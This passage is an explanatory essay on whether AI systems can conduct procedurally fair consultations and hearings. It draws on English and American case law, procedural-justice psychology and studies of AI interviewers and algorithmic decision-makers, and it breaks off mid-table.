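# Can an AI system conduct a consultation or hearing that is procedurally fair?

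## What makes a consultation or hearing fair?

Procedural fairness depends on how someone reaches a decision, not on whether the decision is right. A tribunal that refuses to listen to a claimant acts unfairly even if the claimant had no case. Courts, public bodies, arbitrators and employers must often hear people before deciding something that affects them, and some have begun to use AI systems for parts of that work, including sorting public comments, interviewing people, summarizing transcripts and, in some disputes, drafting the decision.

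In autumn 2026, for example, the Tucson Unified School District in Arizona was considering closing up to ten schools. Families signed petitions and spoke at public hearings to stop or slow the process (Haghighi, 2026, *Free childcare, zero layoffs*). A consultant to the district used ChatGPT to summarise the community's comments on the closures. One member of the district's governing board was concerned about this, and district leaders defended it (Blaser, 2026, *TUSD consultant used AI to parse school closure feedback*). A week later, it looked as if a single board member's vote might decide the plan (Blaser, 2026, *1 vote could block TUSD's school closure plan*).

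ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text and can read, summarise and converse in ordinary language. It writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, so it can condense a thousand letters into a page that reads fluently even if it misrepresents them.

Whether Tucson's families had a fair consultation depends on details such as whether anyone checked the summary against the comments and whether board members read any of the comments themselves. The general question is which steps of hearing people an AI system can assist with or take over without making the procedure unfair. Answering it requires a standard of fairness that predates AI, and the courts have worked one out in some detail.

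### One person's case and everybody's

A hearing is a person's opportunity, before someone makes a decision about them, to answer the case against them and present their own, orally or in writing. Prisoners asking for parole have hearings, as do claimants whose benefits are about to stop. A consultation is an invitation to a group or the public to comment on a proposal before a public body decides on it. Hearings are mostly about facts concerning one person, some of which only that person knows, while consultations are mostly about whether a plan is a good idea.

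Under English law, a public authority owes a general duty of fairness to individuals whose interests its decisions affect, though what the duty requires varies enormously with the circumstances. But the authority has no general duty to consult everyone a measure might affect. A duty to consult usually comes from an Act of Parliament, or from an expectation the authority has created by a promise or an established practice. Consultation is also less demanding than litigation, so the authority need not publish every submission it receives or disclose all the advice it has taken.

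Many cases are borderline. Closing a care home affects its residents as a group, but it threatens each of them about as directly as a court order would. In a case against Devon's county council, the English courts held that the council should have consulted the residents before deciding to close their home. Parents at a school threatened with closure are in a similar position. As a rule of thumb, the courts hold that fairness requires somewhat more when an authority plans to take away something people already have than when people are asking for something new.

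### Hearings: two old rules and a balancing test

For hearings, lawyers traditionally start from two rules of natural justice. The first is to hear the other side, so that nobody loses a right or a benefit without a chance to answer. The second is that nobody may judge their own case, so the person deciding must have no stake in the result and must not have already made up their mind in favour of one party.

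The UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013) illustrates both rules. The Parole Board, which decides whether prisoners can safely be released, had dealt with three prisoners on paper and refused them an oral hearing. One of them, James Reilly, had a disciplinary record that included attempted assault on staff, possession of a knife and disobeying orders. His solicitors wrote that the assault consisted of flicking a sock towards an officer, that he had taken the knife from another prisoner to prevent an incident, and that he had disobeyed the order because he was epileptic and did not want to work near heavy machinery. The board replied that "individual adjudications may have explanations" but that he still had work to do on his behaviour, and it let its paper decision stand.

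The Supreme Court allowed all three appeals. It held that the board should give an oral hearing whenever fairness to the prisoner requires one. Fairness will often require one when important facts are in dispute, or when the board can judge an explanation only by hearing the person give it. The court also required the board to be independent and to appear so, and warned it against favouring the official account of events. Finally, it held that the right to a hearing does not depend on the likelihood of winning. The board refused to release Reilly after he eventually got his oral hearing in 2011, but that does not show the hearing was unnecessary.

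How much of a hearing is enough? American courts answer with a balancing test that the US Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had decided, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. It wrote to him with its reasons, he replied in writing, and his benefits stopped. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to an evidentiary hearing (something close to a trial) before the payments ended rather than afterwards. To decide such claims, the Court said, a judge should consider:

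1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the additional safeguards would cost.

Although the Court wrote no formula, its reasoning implies that an extra safeguard is due when the total harm from the errors it would prevent exceeds the cost of providing it. Eldridge lost under this test. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and a claimant who won later would receive back payments. Disability decisions rested mostly on doctors' reports, which the Court thought could be conveyed well in writing. Giving a hearing to everyone who asked would have cost a good deal, since almost everyone would ask if payments continued in the meantime.

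This method depends heavily on the error rate, which was hard to establish. The parties offered figures for how often the agency's decisions were reversed, ranging from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence at each stage. Justice Brennan, one of two dissenters, pointed out that while Eldridge waited, his home had gone into foreclosure and his family had ended up sleeping in one bed.

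An AI system could change two of the factors in the balancing test, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a full hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, in part because many claimants could not write well enough to make their case and could not adjust a written argument to the points that seemed to worry the official. A system that talks with claimants in plain language at any hour would remove much of the difficulty with writing and might do it cheaply, which would weaken the government's argument about cost. It could help claimants respond to what worries the official only if it could identify those concerns. If it misreported what claimants told it, the risk of error would rise.

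### Consultations: the Gunning principles

English law on fair consultation also began with school closures. In 1985 a judge quashed a decision by the London borough of Brent to close two schools because the council had consulted unlawfully, above all in its dealings with parents. The case was *Gunning*, and the judge adopted four requirements that the barrister Stephen Sedley had proposed:

1. The authority consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
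2. It gives enough reasons for the proposal to let people consider it intelligently and respond.
3. It allows adequate time for them to do so.
4. It takes the responses conscientiously into account when it settles the final proposal.

The last of these is the duty of conscientious consideration, which means the decision-maker must weigh what people said while still open to changing its mind. This duty complements the requirement to consult at a formative stage, because an authority that has already decided cannot weigh responses conscientiously, however many it reads.

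Lower courts applied the four principles for almost thirty years without approval from the Supreme Court or, before it, the House of Lords, as the UK Human Rights Blog noted in *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014). The Supreme Court endorsed them that year in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Central government had abolished a benefit that helped poor households with council tax, the local property tax, and had told councils to design their own schemes with about a tenth less money. Haringey, in north London, proposed to pass the shortfall on to working-age claimants, who would lose roughly a fifth of their support. It hand-delivered a booklet, a questionnaire and a covering letter to about 36,000 households.

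The booklet presented the cut as the inevitable result of the government's decision. It did not mention that the council could instead have raised council tax, trimmed services or drawn on its reserves, which stood at £76.8 million. About 58 percent of English councils had absorbed all or part of the shortfall by such means. Birmingham, which also proposed to reduce support, had set out the alternatives in its consultation and explained its reluctance to adopt them. The Supreme Court held that Haringey's consultation was unlawful. Fairness required the council to tell people that there were other options and, briefly, why it had rejected them, though it did not have to prefer one of them or discuss them at length.

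Haringey appears to have handled the answers fairly well. It received 1,251 completed questionnaires and 36 letters and emails. The councillors who voted on the scheme had a detailed analysis of them, with many quotations, and the council exempted disabled people from the cut in light of the responses. The consultation was still unfair because the council had asked the wrong question. An AI system that summarised all 1,251 questionnaires without a mistake would not have fixed this defect.

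The judges agreed on the result but for different reasons. Lord Wilson treated the duty to consult properly as part of the common law duty to act fairly. Lord Reed thought fairness, in its usual legal sense, was irrelevant when a council was making a general financial scheme for all its residents. He thought this consultation was meant to ensure public participation, and that it failed because people cannot take part meaningfully in a choice they do not know exists. Two other judges agreed with both and saw very little difference between the two approaches. *Fairness and the Common Law Duty to Consult* (Administrative Law Matters), however, considered it unclear which approach would prevail in later cases.

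The disagreement could matter once a machine sorts the responses. If the organisers of a consultation owe something to each person who replies, losing one person's argument wrongs that person. If its purpose is to let the public take part, a system that lost a few responses at random but conveyed every argument might be fair enough. A system that regularly lost the arguments of people who write badly would be unfair on either view.

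### Three reasons for a fair procedure

In a well-known critique of the *Mathews* balancing test, *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw argued that the test focuses on technique and neglects values, so it helps a judge choose among procedures without explaining what procedures are for. The English judgments explain more about that purpose. Together they give three main reasons for fair procedures, and an AI system's prospects of conducting a fair consultation or hearing look quite different under each.

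The first reason is accuracy. A decision-maker who hears from the people affected receives more of the relevant information and gets it tested. In *Osborn* the lower courts had treated accuracy as almost the only reason, so they thought a prisoner should have an oral hearing only if it would help the board reach the right answer. If they had been right, whether an AI system can conduct a fair hearing would be an empirical question. A machine that gathered and passed on people's information as well as a human official would be just as fair, and one that did so better would be fairer.

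The UK Supreme Court thought the lower courts had overlooked one reason for holding a hearing, which is respect for the person affected. Lord Reed wrote that justice requires a procedure that pays due respect to people whose rights a decision significantly affects, by letting them take part if they have something relevant to say. He quoted the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argued that applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has a point of view and can explain themselves. Lord Reed also repeated an old judicial remark that even God did not sentence Adam before calling on him to make his defence. An omniscient God had nothing to learn from Adam, so if Adam was still owed a hearing, accuracy cannot be the only reason for holding one.

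The story of Adam bears on hearings conducted by AI. If a system could predict, from a prisoner's file, everything he would say at a hearing and how much weight each point deserved, then on the accuracy view nobody would need to hear him. On Lord Reed's view, deciding without hearing him would still deny him something he was owed. The example shows only that predicting what a person would say is no substitute for listening to them, not that a machine cannot conduct the hearing. Whether respect requires a human listener is a separate question, with arguments on both sides.

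The third reason is political participation, meaning that people whom a decision will bind should have a part in making it. In *Moseley*, Lord Wilson carried over accuracy and the avoidance of a sense of injustice from *Osborn* and added this reason for consultations, which he said reflected "the democratic principle at the heart of our society". He thought it especially relevant to choosing a scheme for a whole borough, and less so to closing a particular care home or school. Participation requires that the public's arguments reach the people with the power to decide while those arguments could still affect the decision. It does not require the decision-maker to side with the majority of respondents. Haringey's main proposal split them almost evenly, with 43 percent for and 44 percent against, and nothing in the judgment obliged the council to decide by the number of responses on each side.

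*Osborn* gives one more reason for fair procedure, the rule of law. Officials who must listen to people with something relevant to say are more likely to act as the law requires. This reason mostly overlaps with accuracy, since both concern getting decisions right, although here the standard is the law governing the official.

American and British courts also treat cost differently. Under *Mathews*, the burden on the government is one of three factors a judge weighs, though it is never decisive alone. Lord Reed warned the Parole Board against refusing oral hearings to save time, trouble and expense. He also doubted that refusing them saved much, given the cost of keeping a harmless prisoner locked up or releasing a dangerous one. This difference is likely to matter for AI because saving money is among its main attractions in this area.

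### Being fair and seeming fair

Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a procedure to be, and researchers usually measure it by asking participants to rate the procedure on a scale. It has practical consequences. In *Osborn*, Lord Reed cited research on prisoners who thought the Parole Board's procedures unfair, and whose anger and despair affected their motivation and respect for authority. But perceived fairness is different from fairness itself. Lord Hoffmann had earlier said that a fair hearing avoids the sense of injustice a person would otherwise feel. Lord Reed preferred to consider first the reason for that feeling, which is that the procedure failed to respect the person. If only the feeling mattered, it could be dealt with by managing people's impressions.

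A procedure can seem fair without being fair. Haringey's letter ended with "Be heard – have your say", but most of those who answered probably did not know that the council had hidden the important choice. At least ten responses proposed cutting services instead, and at least eleven proposed a higher council tax. The clergyman and anti-poverty campaigner Paul Nicolson protested that there was no consultation on the central issue. He was right, but unlike the average recipient of the form, he knew what other councils were doing.

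A fair process can also seem unfair, because people who lose often feel unheard. The Royal Brompton Hospital went to court over a consultation on which London hospitals should perform heart surgery on children, convinced that it had been unfair. The Court of Appeal found that the consultation was lawful and that the advisory body running it had made clear that people were free to argue the Royal Brompton's case.

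AI makes it easier for people to feel heard when no one takes their views into account. A language model can be courteous and patient with everyone and acknowledge every point they make, whether or not those points reach a decision-maker. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned in his lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025) that chatbots can create "the illusion of responsiveness" while hiding the absence of meaningful human oversight or thought. A high satisfaction score for an AI interviewer is therefore good evidence of how the interview felt but weak evidence that anyone took the answers into account.

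### The steps of hearing people

"Using AI in a consultation" can mean anything from correcting the spelling in a leaflet to making the decision, so it helps to break the work into steps. Eight steps cover most hearings and consultations, though small ones combine several.

| Step | In a consultation on closing a school | In a hearing about one person's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | The authority publishes the proposal, its reasons and the realistic alternatives | The agency tells the claimant what it proposes and on what evidence |
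| Invite | It opens meetings and a comment form, and leaves enough time | It offers a date, or a deadline for a written answer |
| Question | Staff ask people what they mean and what they would prefer | The hearing officer asks about gaps and disputed facts |
| Record | Someone keeps the comments and the minutes | Someone makes a transcript or a file |
| Summarise | Someone condenses the comments into themes, the points that recur in them | Someone condenses the file for the person deciding |
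| Weigh | Board members consider the arguments with a mind that could still change | The officer tests the claimant's account against the other evidence |
| Decide | The board votes | The officer rules |
| Give reasons | The board explains its choice and answers the main objections | The officer explains the ruling to the claimant |

The legal rules attach to particular steps. Haringey went wrong at informing, and Reilly's case went wrong at questioning, because nobody asked him about the sock. The rule against judging one's own cause applies mainly to weighing and deciding, but a biased summary can do the same damage earlier, where it is harder to see. For the same reason, it is useful to separate the hearer, meaning whoever or whatever receives what people say, from the decision-maker, the person or body with the legal power to decide and the duty to answer for the decision. They may be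 the same people in a village meeting, but they almost never are in a large consultation. English and American judges considered how far a decision-maker may let others do the hearing long before there were language models.

So far, consultations have used AI mainly at the stages in the middle of the table. Tucson's consultant used it to summarise. The Consultation Institute's *Consultation and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from a British body that trains officials to run consultations, lists uses such as grouping responses into themes, making documents easier to read and writing up meetings quickly. A later page, the Institute's *AI in consultation analysis*, describes public bodies across the UK using generative AI to analyse what consultees wrote. The Institute argues that, legally, if a summary leaves out or distorts what people said, the decision-maker cannot have conscientiously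 taken their views into account, even if they received a report. Its earlier guidance went further and stated flatly that a consultation is unlawful if the AI misses an argument that requires a response.

The Institute sells training and advice on this risk, and it cites no judgment in which a court has struck down a consultation for that reason. Human analysts miss arguments too, and the *Gunning* principles do not require a flawless reading of responses. Still, the argument has force where the decision-maker sees only the summary, because a point left out of it cannot influence the decision. In *Haringey*, only a handful of responses raised the alternatives that the council had left out, and the court decided the case on that point.

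## Do people feel fairly heard by a machine?

Critics of AI judges expect people to feel unheard by a machine, however well it works. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people rate a procedure as fair, and some have repeated their experiments with an algorithm in place of the official.

### The voice effect

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared ways of settling mock disputes. A third party always made the decision, but people preferred procedures that let the disputants present their own evidence over those in which an official gathered it. Thibaut and Walker explained that whoever controls what the judge hears has some influence over the decision. Later researchers used the term "voice effect" for the broader finding that people rate a procedure as fairer when it gives them voice, meaning a chance to state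 their views to whoever is deciding.

Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, proposed in 1980 that people also judge a procedure by whether it treats cases consistently, suppresses bias, uses accurate information, allows mistakes to be corrected, represents the concerns of the people affected and respects ordinary ethical standards. A machine might plausibly do better than an official on consistency and bias. Representation is the criterion closest to voice.

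E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different account of voice in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). On their view, an authority that listens to someone shows that it regards them as a full member of the group, and people value this even if it gets them nothing. The two accounts lead to different predictions about a person who speaks too late to affect the outcome. If voice matters only because it brings influence, speaking after the decision should not make the process seem fairer.

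In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 undergraduates a task and a goal to meet. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards, when they could no longer change the goal, still rated it fairer than those who could not comment. Students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of being able to comment.

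To feel fairly heard, people must be able to speak and must also believe that someone considered what they said. In a 2002 study by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones, speaking up lowered fairness ratings when people thought they had little chance of influencing the result.

The two accounts also have different implications for machines. If people want influence, an AI hearer should satisfy them as long as their arguments reach the decision. If they want recognition, it is less clear how much they would value a machine's attention, since a machine is not a fellow member of any group. The institution might still show respect by providing the machine, or disrespect by not sending a person.

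### A human judge and an algorithm compared

The most detailed evidence on hearings comes from two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). American adults read a short story about a man called John Smith and rated the procedure he went through. Depending on the version, John asks for a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her. His request is denied in every version.

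The researchers varied three other features of the story at random:

- The decision-maker was either an experienced human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly accurate.
- John either had a hearing or did not. Before the algorithm, a hearing meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words, from which the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions.
- The decision was either easy to follow or not. An easy decision used a flowchart that anyone could rerun with different facts to see what would change. The other kind was rigorous but too complex to describe simply.

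The study combined three stories with three factors that each had two options, which gave 24 versions (a 3×2×2×2 design). Each participant read one version and then rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The first study, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants. Those who read about an algorithm gave ratings 0.466 points lower on average than those who read about a human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points and an understandable decision by 0.305. The second study, in March 2021, used only the bail story but had 5,086 participants, which made it easier to detect whether a hearing raises ratings more for a human judge than for an algorithm. Ratings for the algorithm were 0.578 points lower on average than for the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.287 points and an understandable decision by 0.295.

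A simple calculation from these figures uses as its baseline a human who offers no hearing and gives an opaque decision, and assumes that the average effects can be added together.

| Procedure | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, no hearing, opaque decision | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm, no hearing, opaque decision | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Algorithm, hearing and understandable decision | +0.136 | +0.004 |
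| Human, hearing and understandable decision | +0.602 | +0.582 |

In the second study, the two improvements together add 0.582 points to the ratings, almost exactly canceling the 0.578-point penalty. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings between an algorithm that offered both improvements and a human who offered neither. They call this algorithmic offsetting.

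But the last row of the table shows that the whole gap comes back if the human judge also offers a hearing and an understandable decision. The gap may even grow. In the second study, a hearing raised the human's rating by 0.355 and the algorithm's by only 0.226, and an understandable decision raised them by 0.342 and 0.261. The differences between the human's and the algorithm's gains are small enough to be chance, but taken at face value they imply a gap of nearly 0.7 points when both judges offer both a hearing and an understandable decision.

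An AI may make up for not being human by hearing people out and explaining its decision, but this depends on what it replaces. People who never spoke to the prisoner Reilly refused him on paper, and an AI that heard him out and explained its ruling might have seemed no less fair. An AI that replaced a proper oral hearing would probably seem less fair, even if it copied every feature of the hearing.

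All these effects are small compared with other differences in the data. In the first study, the human arbitrator in the camera case averaged about 3.6, while the algorithm that sentenced John for manslaughter averaged about 4.4. Participants evidently reacted to more than the kind of judge, and Chen and colleagues suggest they may have distrusted private arbitration. In the second study, the kind of decision-maker and the presence of a hearing together accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in ratings.

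### Why the algorithm scored lower

In the second study, Chen and colleagues tested whether people rate algorithms as less fair because a machine cannot listen or sympathise. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief explains. If people who think the human and the algorithm equally accurate also rate them equally fair, then beliefs about accuracy explain the whole gap in fairness ratings.

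Of the four beliefs the researchers measured, the belief that the algorithm was less accurate explained 29.3 percent of the gap, and the belief that it considered the facts less thoroughly explained 27.3 percent. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12.0 percent, and doubts about whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments explained only 2.0 percent. Evidently many participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though they had been told in the story that it was accurate. If so, a published record of correct decisions might do more to close the gap than a friendlier manner.

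This finding is easy to overstate, though. In the experiment, John got a hearing equally often before the algorithm and the human, so voice could explain little of the difference in their ratings. A hearing still raised ratings for both. The analysis also assumes that no unmeasured attitude shapes both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but someone who dislikes computers would probably rate an algorithm lower on both accuracy and fairness. The dislike's effect would then appear in the analysis as an effect of perceived accuracy.

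The design has other limits. Participants imagined a stranger's case and guessed how he felt, rather than having a hearing of their own. A person who has waited months to explain why their benefits should continue might care much more, or care about different things. John always lost, so the study doesn't show how winners would react, although losers' acceptance is the hardest to obtain. A real system also comes without a guarantee of high accuracy. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had had a hearing, which probably made the measured effect of a hearing smaller than it would be among attentive readers. The algorithm in the story recorded what John said without replying, whereas a current language model could ask him what he meant.

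People can rate machines above humans on at least one of Leventhal's criteria, impartiality. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for a job at two companies, one where a manager chose and one where an AI did. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average was +4.18. Yet 76.7 percent wanted the human to decide their own case. They also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the human, and one wrote that the machine would not take their charm into account. In later experiments, the preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to the human's possible bias.

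Some people who prefer a human decider may be hoping for a bias in their favour, so the preference is doubtful evidence about fairness. Thibaut and Walker's account fits them well, since they want to be heard by someone they can influence.

### Reasons and human oversight

An authority can also make a decision seem fairer by explaining it. In *Beyond 'Voice'*, Bies reported evidence that justifying a decision improves people's judgment of the procedure, separately from the effect of voice. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether explanations also make automated decisions seem fairer. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three imagined cases: an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's degree. An official signed the letter in the human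 version, while the letter in the automated version was unsigned and stated that the decision was entirely automated.

The letters also differed in their explanations. Some gave only the result, and some added that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations", which does not explain the decision. Others stated the general rule, and the most informative applied it to the person. In one of these, the mother might read that the centres she had chosen were full, or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres farther away.

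With no explanation, the automated letter scored 0.58 points below the human one on a 7-point scale, about the same penalty as in the American bail study. With reasons specific to the person, the gap shrank to about 0.2. Specific reasons raised the scores of both letters, with a larger gain for the automated one. Together, these figures put an automated letter with specific reasons about 0.6 points above a human letter with none. In the daycare case a clear gap remained even with specific reasons, while in the other two cases it was no longer statistically significant.

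Henning and Langenbach averaged participants' ratings of the decision itself and of how the authority had treated the applicant. The two ratings were very highly correlated (0.88), so participants hardly distinguished a fair procedure from a fair result. Because courts insist on this distinction, the scores are at best a rough guide to procedural fairness.

More human oversight of automated public decisions can also make them seem fairer, according to an earlier study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) that Henning and Langenbach cite. This fits the American results, because people who doubt a machine's accuracy have reason to want someone to check it. But the finding is about what people believe the overseer does, so an official who approves every output unread might reassure them just as well as one who checks it carefully.

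### Conversations with an AI

In the studies described so far, people only read about a machine. In other research, people have received messages from an AI or talked to one, but mostly about emotional troubles, where there is no claim to decide.

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested the effect of who wrote a reply separately from the effect of who people thought had written it. Replies by AI made people feel more heard than replies by humans did, but people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises labelling research and reports that people felt about equally heard by the AI and the human when both were accurately labelled. The benefit of the AI's better wording and the negative effect of the AI label seem roughly to cancel out.

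The effect of the label has held up in later work. In the experiment reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled some as human. People rated the replies labelled as human as more empathetic, but rated them lower the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. As the title suggests, many people still chose a human when they could. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, likewise found that AI had an advantage in creating closeness only when people believed it was human.

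These results weaken the argument that AI should be used in hearings because it makes people feel heard. People get the full benefit only when they do not know they are talking to an AI, so a public body that discloses this should expect a smaller benefit, perhaps none.

Knowing that the listener is a machine also has advantages. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 participants who received support after small social injuries such as a rude remark. In four of the studies, participants had real conversations about their own experiences. People worried less about being thought badly of when the support came from an AI, and they felt better as a result. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so it more easily exceeded their expectations.

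A claimant in a benefits hearing may find it hard to tell an official about debt, incontinence or a violent partner, and may leave out facts that would win the case. If a machine made such things easier to say, the decision-maker would have better evidence. But Raveendhran and Foulk attribute the relief people feel with AI to a belief that it has no social motive to judge them. A claimant who knows that the machine will assess their credibility, or send the transcript to an official who will, might be as guarded as they would be with an official.

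The researchers recruited employed American adults online and measured their feelings immediately after the conversation. No participant's income or liberty depended on what they said. So these experiments give good evidence that people can feel heard by what they know is an AI, but only indirect evidence that the losing party in a hearing would accept how an AI conducted it.

### What people expect from a consultation

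Consultations raise the question in a milder form, because few people who fill in a government questionnaire expect a conversation. In summer 2023 the UK's Department for Transport commissioned workshops with 71 members of the public in London, Newport and Glasgow. Its researchers also interviewed ten people who had recently written to public authorities or answered a consultation, and nine representatives of organisations that deal with the department. The department's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) reports that most participants were comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses. They were less comfortable with AI drafting replies to letters, because they doubted that it could answer an emotional message with empathy.

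They accepted AI analysis partly because they saw it as data work, which machines do well, and partly because they assumed officials would combine thousands of responses anyway. Few worried about losing personal attention they had never expected. This fits research on voice, which suggests that people resent being denied a hearing most when they expected one. The same people might react differently if an AI replaced the public meeting about their child's school.

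Their comfort also depended on human oversight. Participants wanted a person to check the output and answer for mistakes, and one in Glasgow was content because "it will be ok'd by a human at the end". Some suspected that civil servants would come to trust the AI and stop checking properly. Others replied that tired officials already miss things. Participants expected AI to have trouble with sarcasm, slang, bad spelling and long answers that make several points. Of the wordings the researchers offered for telling the public about AI, participants supported the most open, which disclosed the AI's role and that a human had fully checked the result.

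The Department for Transport study shows what a small group found acceptable after hearing the department's plans and its proposed safeguards. It does not show how respondents feel once an AI has read their answers, and most workshop participants had never answered a consultation. Some of the organisations also doubted that faster analysis by AI would speed up government responses, which in their experience came late because ministers disliked what the public had told them.

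### When a sham hearing feels fair

All of this research measures perceptions of fairness, which can be wrong. The students in the 1990 study thought a procedure was fairer because they could comment on a goal, even though it had already been set. A public consultation run this way would breach the requirement to consult while proposals are still at a formative stage. People who thought it was fair would have been misled, or would at least be satisfied with less than the law requires.

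Empty reasons can have the same effect. In the German experiment, a bare statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations raised ratings of human decisions by about 0.4 points and of automated ones by about 0.3. For human decisions, that was nearly half the gain from a real explanation. An official could therefore raise ratings somewhat by adding one sentence, without any extra work on the decision.

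Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an authority could use their proposal, offsetting, to manipulate people by adding long hearings that never change a machine's decision or explanations that soothe but are untrue. They call the underlying worry, that people might believe AI judges are fair when they are not, "false consciousness". The chatbots that worried Lord Sales make it more pressing because they remove a practical limit on pretending to listen. Without them, an official would have to sit through a thousand conversations to pretend to listen to a thousand residents.

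People can react worse to a hearing they recognise as a sham than to no hearing at all, but they need some sign that it is a sham. A person whose application fails usually cannot tell whether the decision-maker weighed their argument and rejected it or never saw it. Fairness ratings are therefore least reliable for detecting the errors an AI system is most likely to make, which are errors in telling the decision-maker what people said.

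Chen and colleagues think that anyone designing a fair procedure should take the ratings into account, for two reasons. They suggest that ordinary people's sense of fairness may deserve weight for its own sake, and they point to research linking perceived fairness to obedience to the law. Work on organisations gives the second reason some support. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, summarise evidence that the fairness of the outcome matters more to people's satisfaction with a result, while the fairness of the procedure matters more to their opinion of the institution behind it. *High procedural fairness* reports a related pattern among employees, whose support for an organisation falls less after a bad outcome when they think the procedure was fair. This would benefit a council that must close a school and then keep working with the parents. The link is less certain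 for AI, because Chen and colleagues measured how fair people found an algorithm but relied on research about human authorities for the effect on obedience.

Compliance also can't be used to distinguish a fair hearing from a convincing sham, since people would cooperate after either one until someone discovered the difference. The prospect of compliance gives authorities a reason to want people's trust, but the duty to deserve that trust has to rest on something else, such as the respect and accuracy that the courts cite.

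But perceptions do affect accuracy. A claimant who expects a machine to ignore them may write two lines when they would have told an official the whole story, and a resident who expects the same may not respond at all. The decision-maker then knows less, although the system may pass on everything it receives accurately. So an authority that introduces AI has a reason to monitor whether people trust the system, even if the authority cares only about reaching the right decision.

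## Can an AI gather people's views fairly?

Nobody from the Parole Board asked James Reilly about the sock. An official with a spare hour probably would have, but public bodies rarely have an hour for each person they affect, and in a consultation most people get a web form. The argument for an AI interviewer, a language model that asks people questions and follows up on their answers, is that it can hold a thousand conversations at once. Whether those conversations are fair depends on the questions and the record. Even a perfect interviewer would hear only from the people who come forward.

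### How an AI interviewer works

A human interviewer who wants comparable answers from many people works from a guide that lists the main questions and some possible follow-ups. An AI interviewer uses the same kind of guide. After each answer, the program gives the language model the guide and the conversation so far, and the model writes the next question. The program saves every message, so a full transcript exists as soon as the conversation ends. Spoken interviews also need a speech recogniser to turn the person's words into text and a speech generator to read the model's replies aloud.

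Designers differ in how much freedom they give the model. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, used one model, GPT-4o, with one set of written instructions. The first part of the instructions describes the topic, for example by telling the model to ask up to 30 questions to find out why someone votes as they do. The rest draws on sociologists' advice about interviewing and tells the model to let people bring up what matters to them, ask about real events, and never suggest an answer. To change the topic, the researchers rewrite only the first part.

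Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, kept much tighter control. They wrote all the main questions in advance and divided the work among three components. One checks whether the person has already answered the next main question, and if so, the program skips it. Another rewords questions to fit what the person has said, and the third writes the follow-ups. This design suits a hearing better, because an official can justify every main question beforehand. Its weakness is that the program may skip a question by mistake, and the claimant would never learn that the question existed.

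### Compared with a form and a human interviewer

A web form doesn't ask people follow-up questions about what they write. To measure what such questions add, Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned 466 Americans to describe what makes their lives meaningful in either an AI interview or open text boxes. The interviews produced an average of 460 words and the text boxes 190. Experts who compared the two kinds of response thought the interview gave a deeper understanding in 75 percent of cases and the text boxes in 2.5 percent. Participants saw less of a difference. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how well their answers summed up their views at 3.58 after an interview and 3.45 after using the text boxes.

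The interview also seems to have affected the participants' thinking. Afterwards, 52 percent said they could clearly identify what gave their lives meaning, compared with 41 percent of those who filled in the boxes. This could be a benefit in a consultation, since many people have only a vague idea of what they think about a planning scheme until someone asks. But the questions can also shape the views they are supposed to collect.

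Geiecke and Jaravel then compared the AI with human interviewers who had PhD-level training in sociology. A separate group of sociologists graded the transcripts from 1 to 5, where 3 was what an average expert could have achieved with the same person in half an hour. They gave one grade for how the interview compared with an expert typing in an online chat, and another for how it compared with an expert in the same room.

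| Interview | Grade against an expert online | Grade against an expert in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
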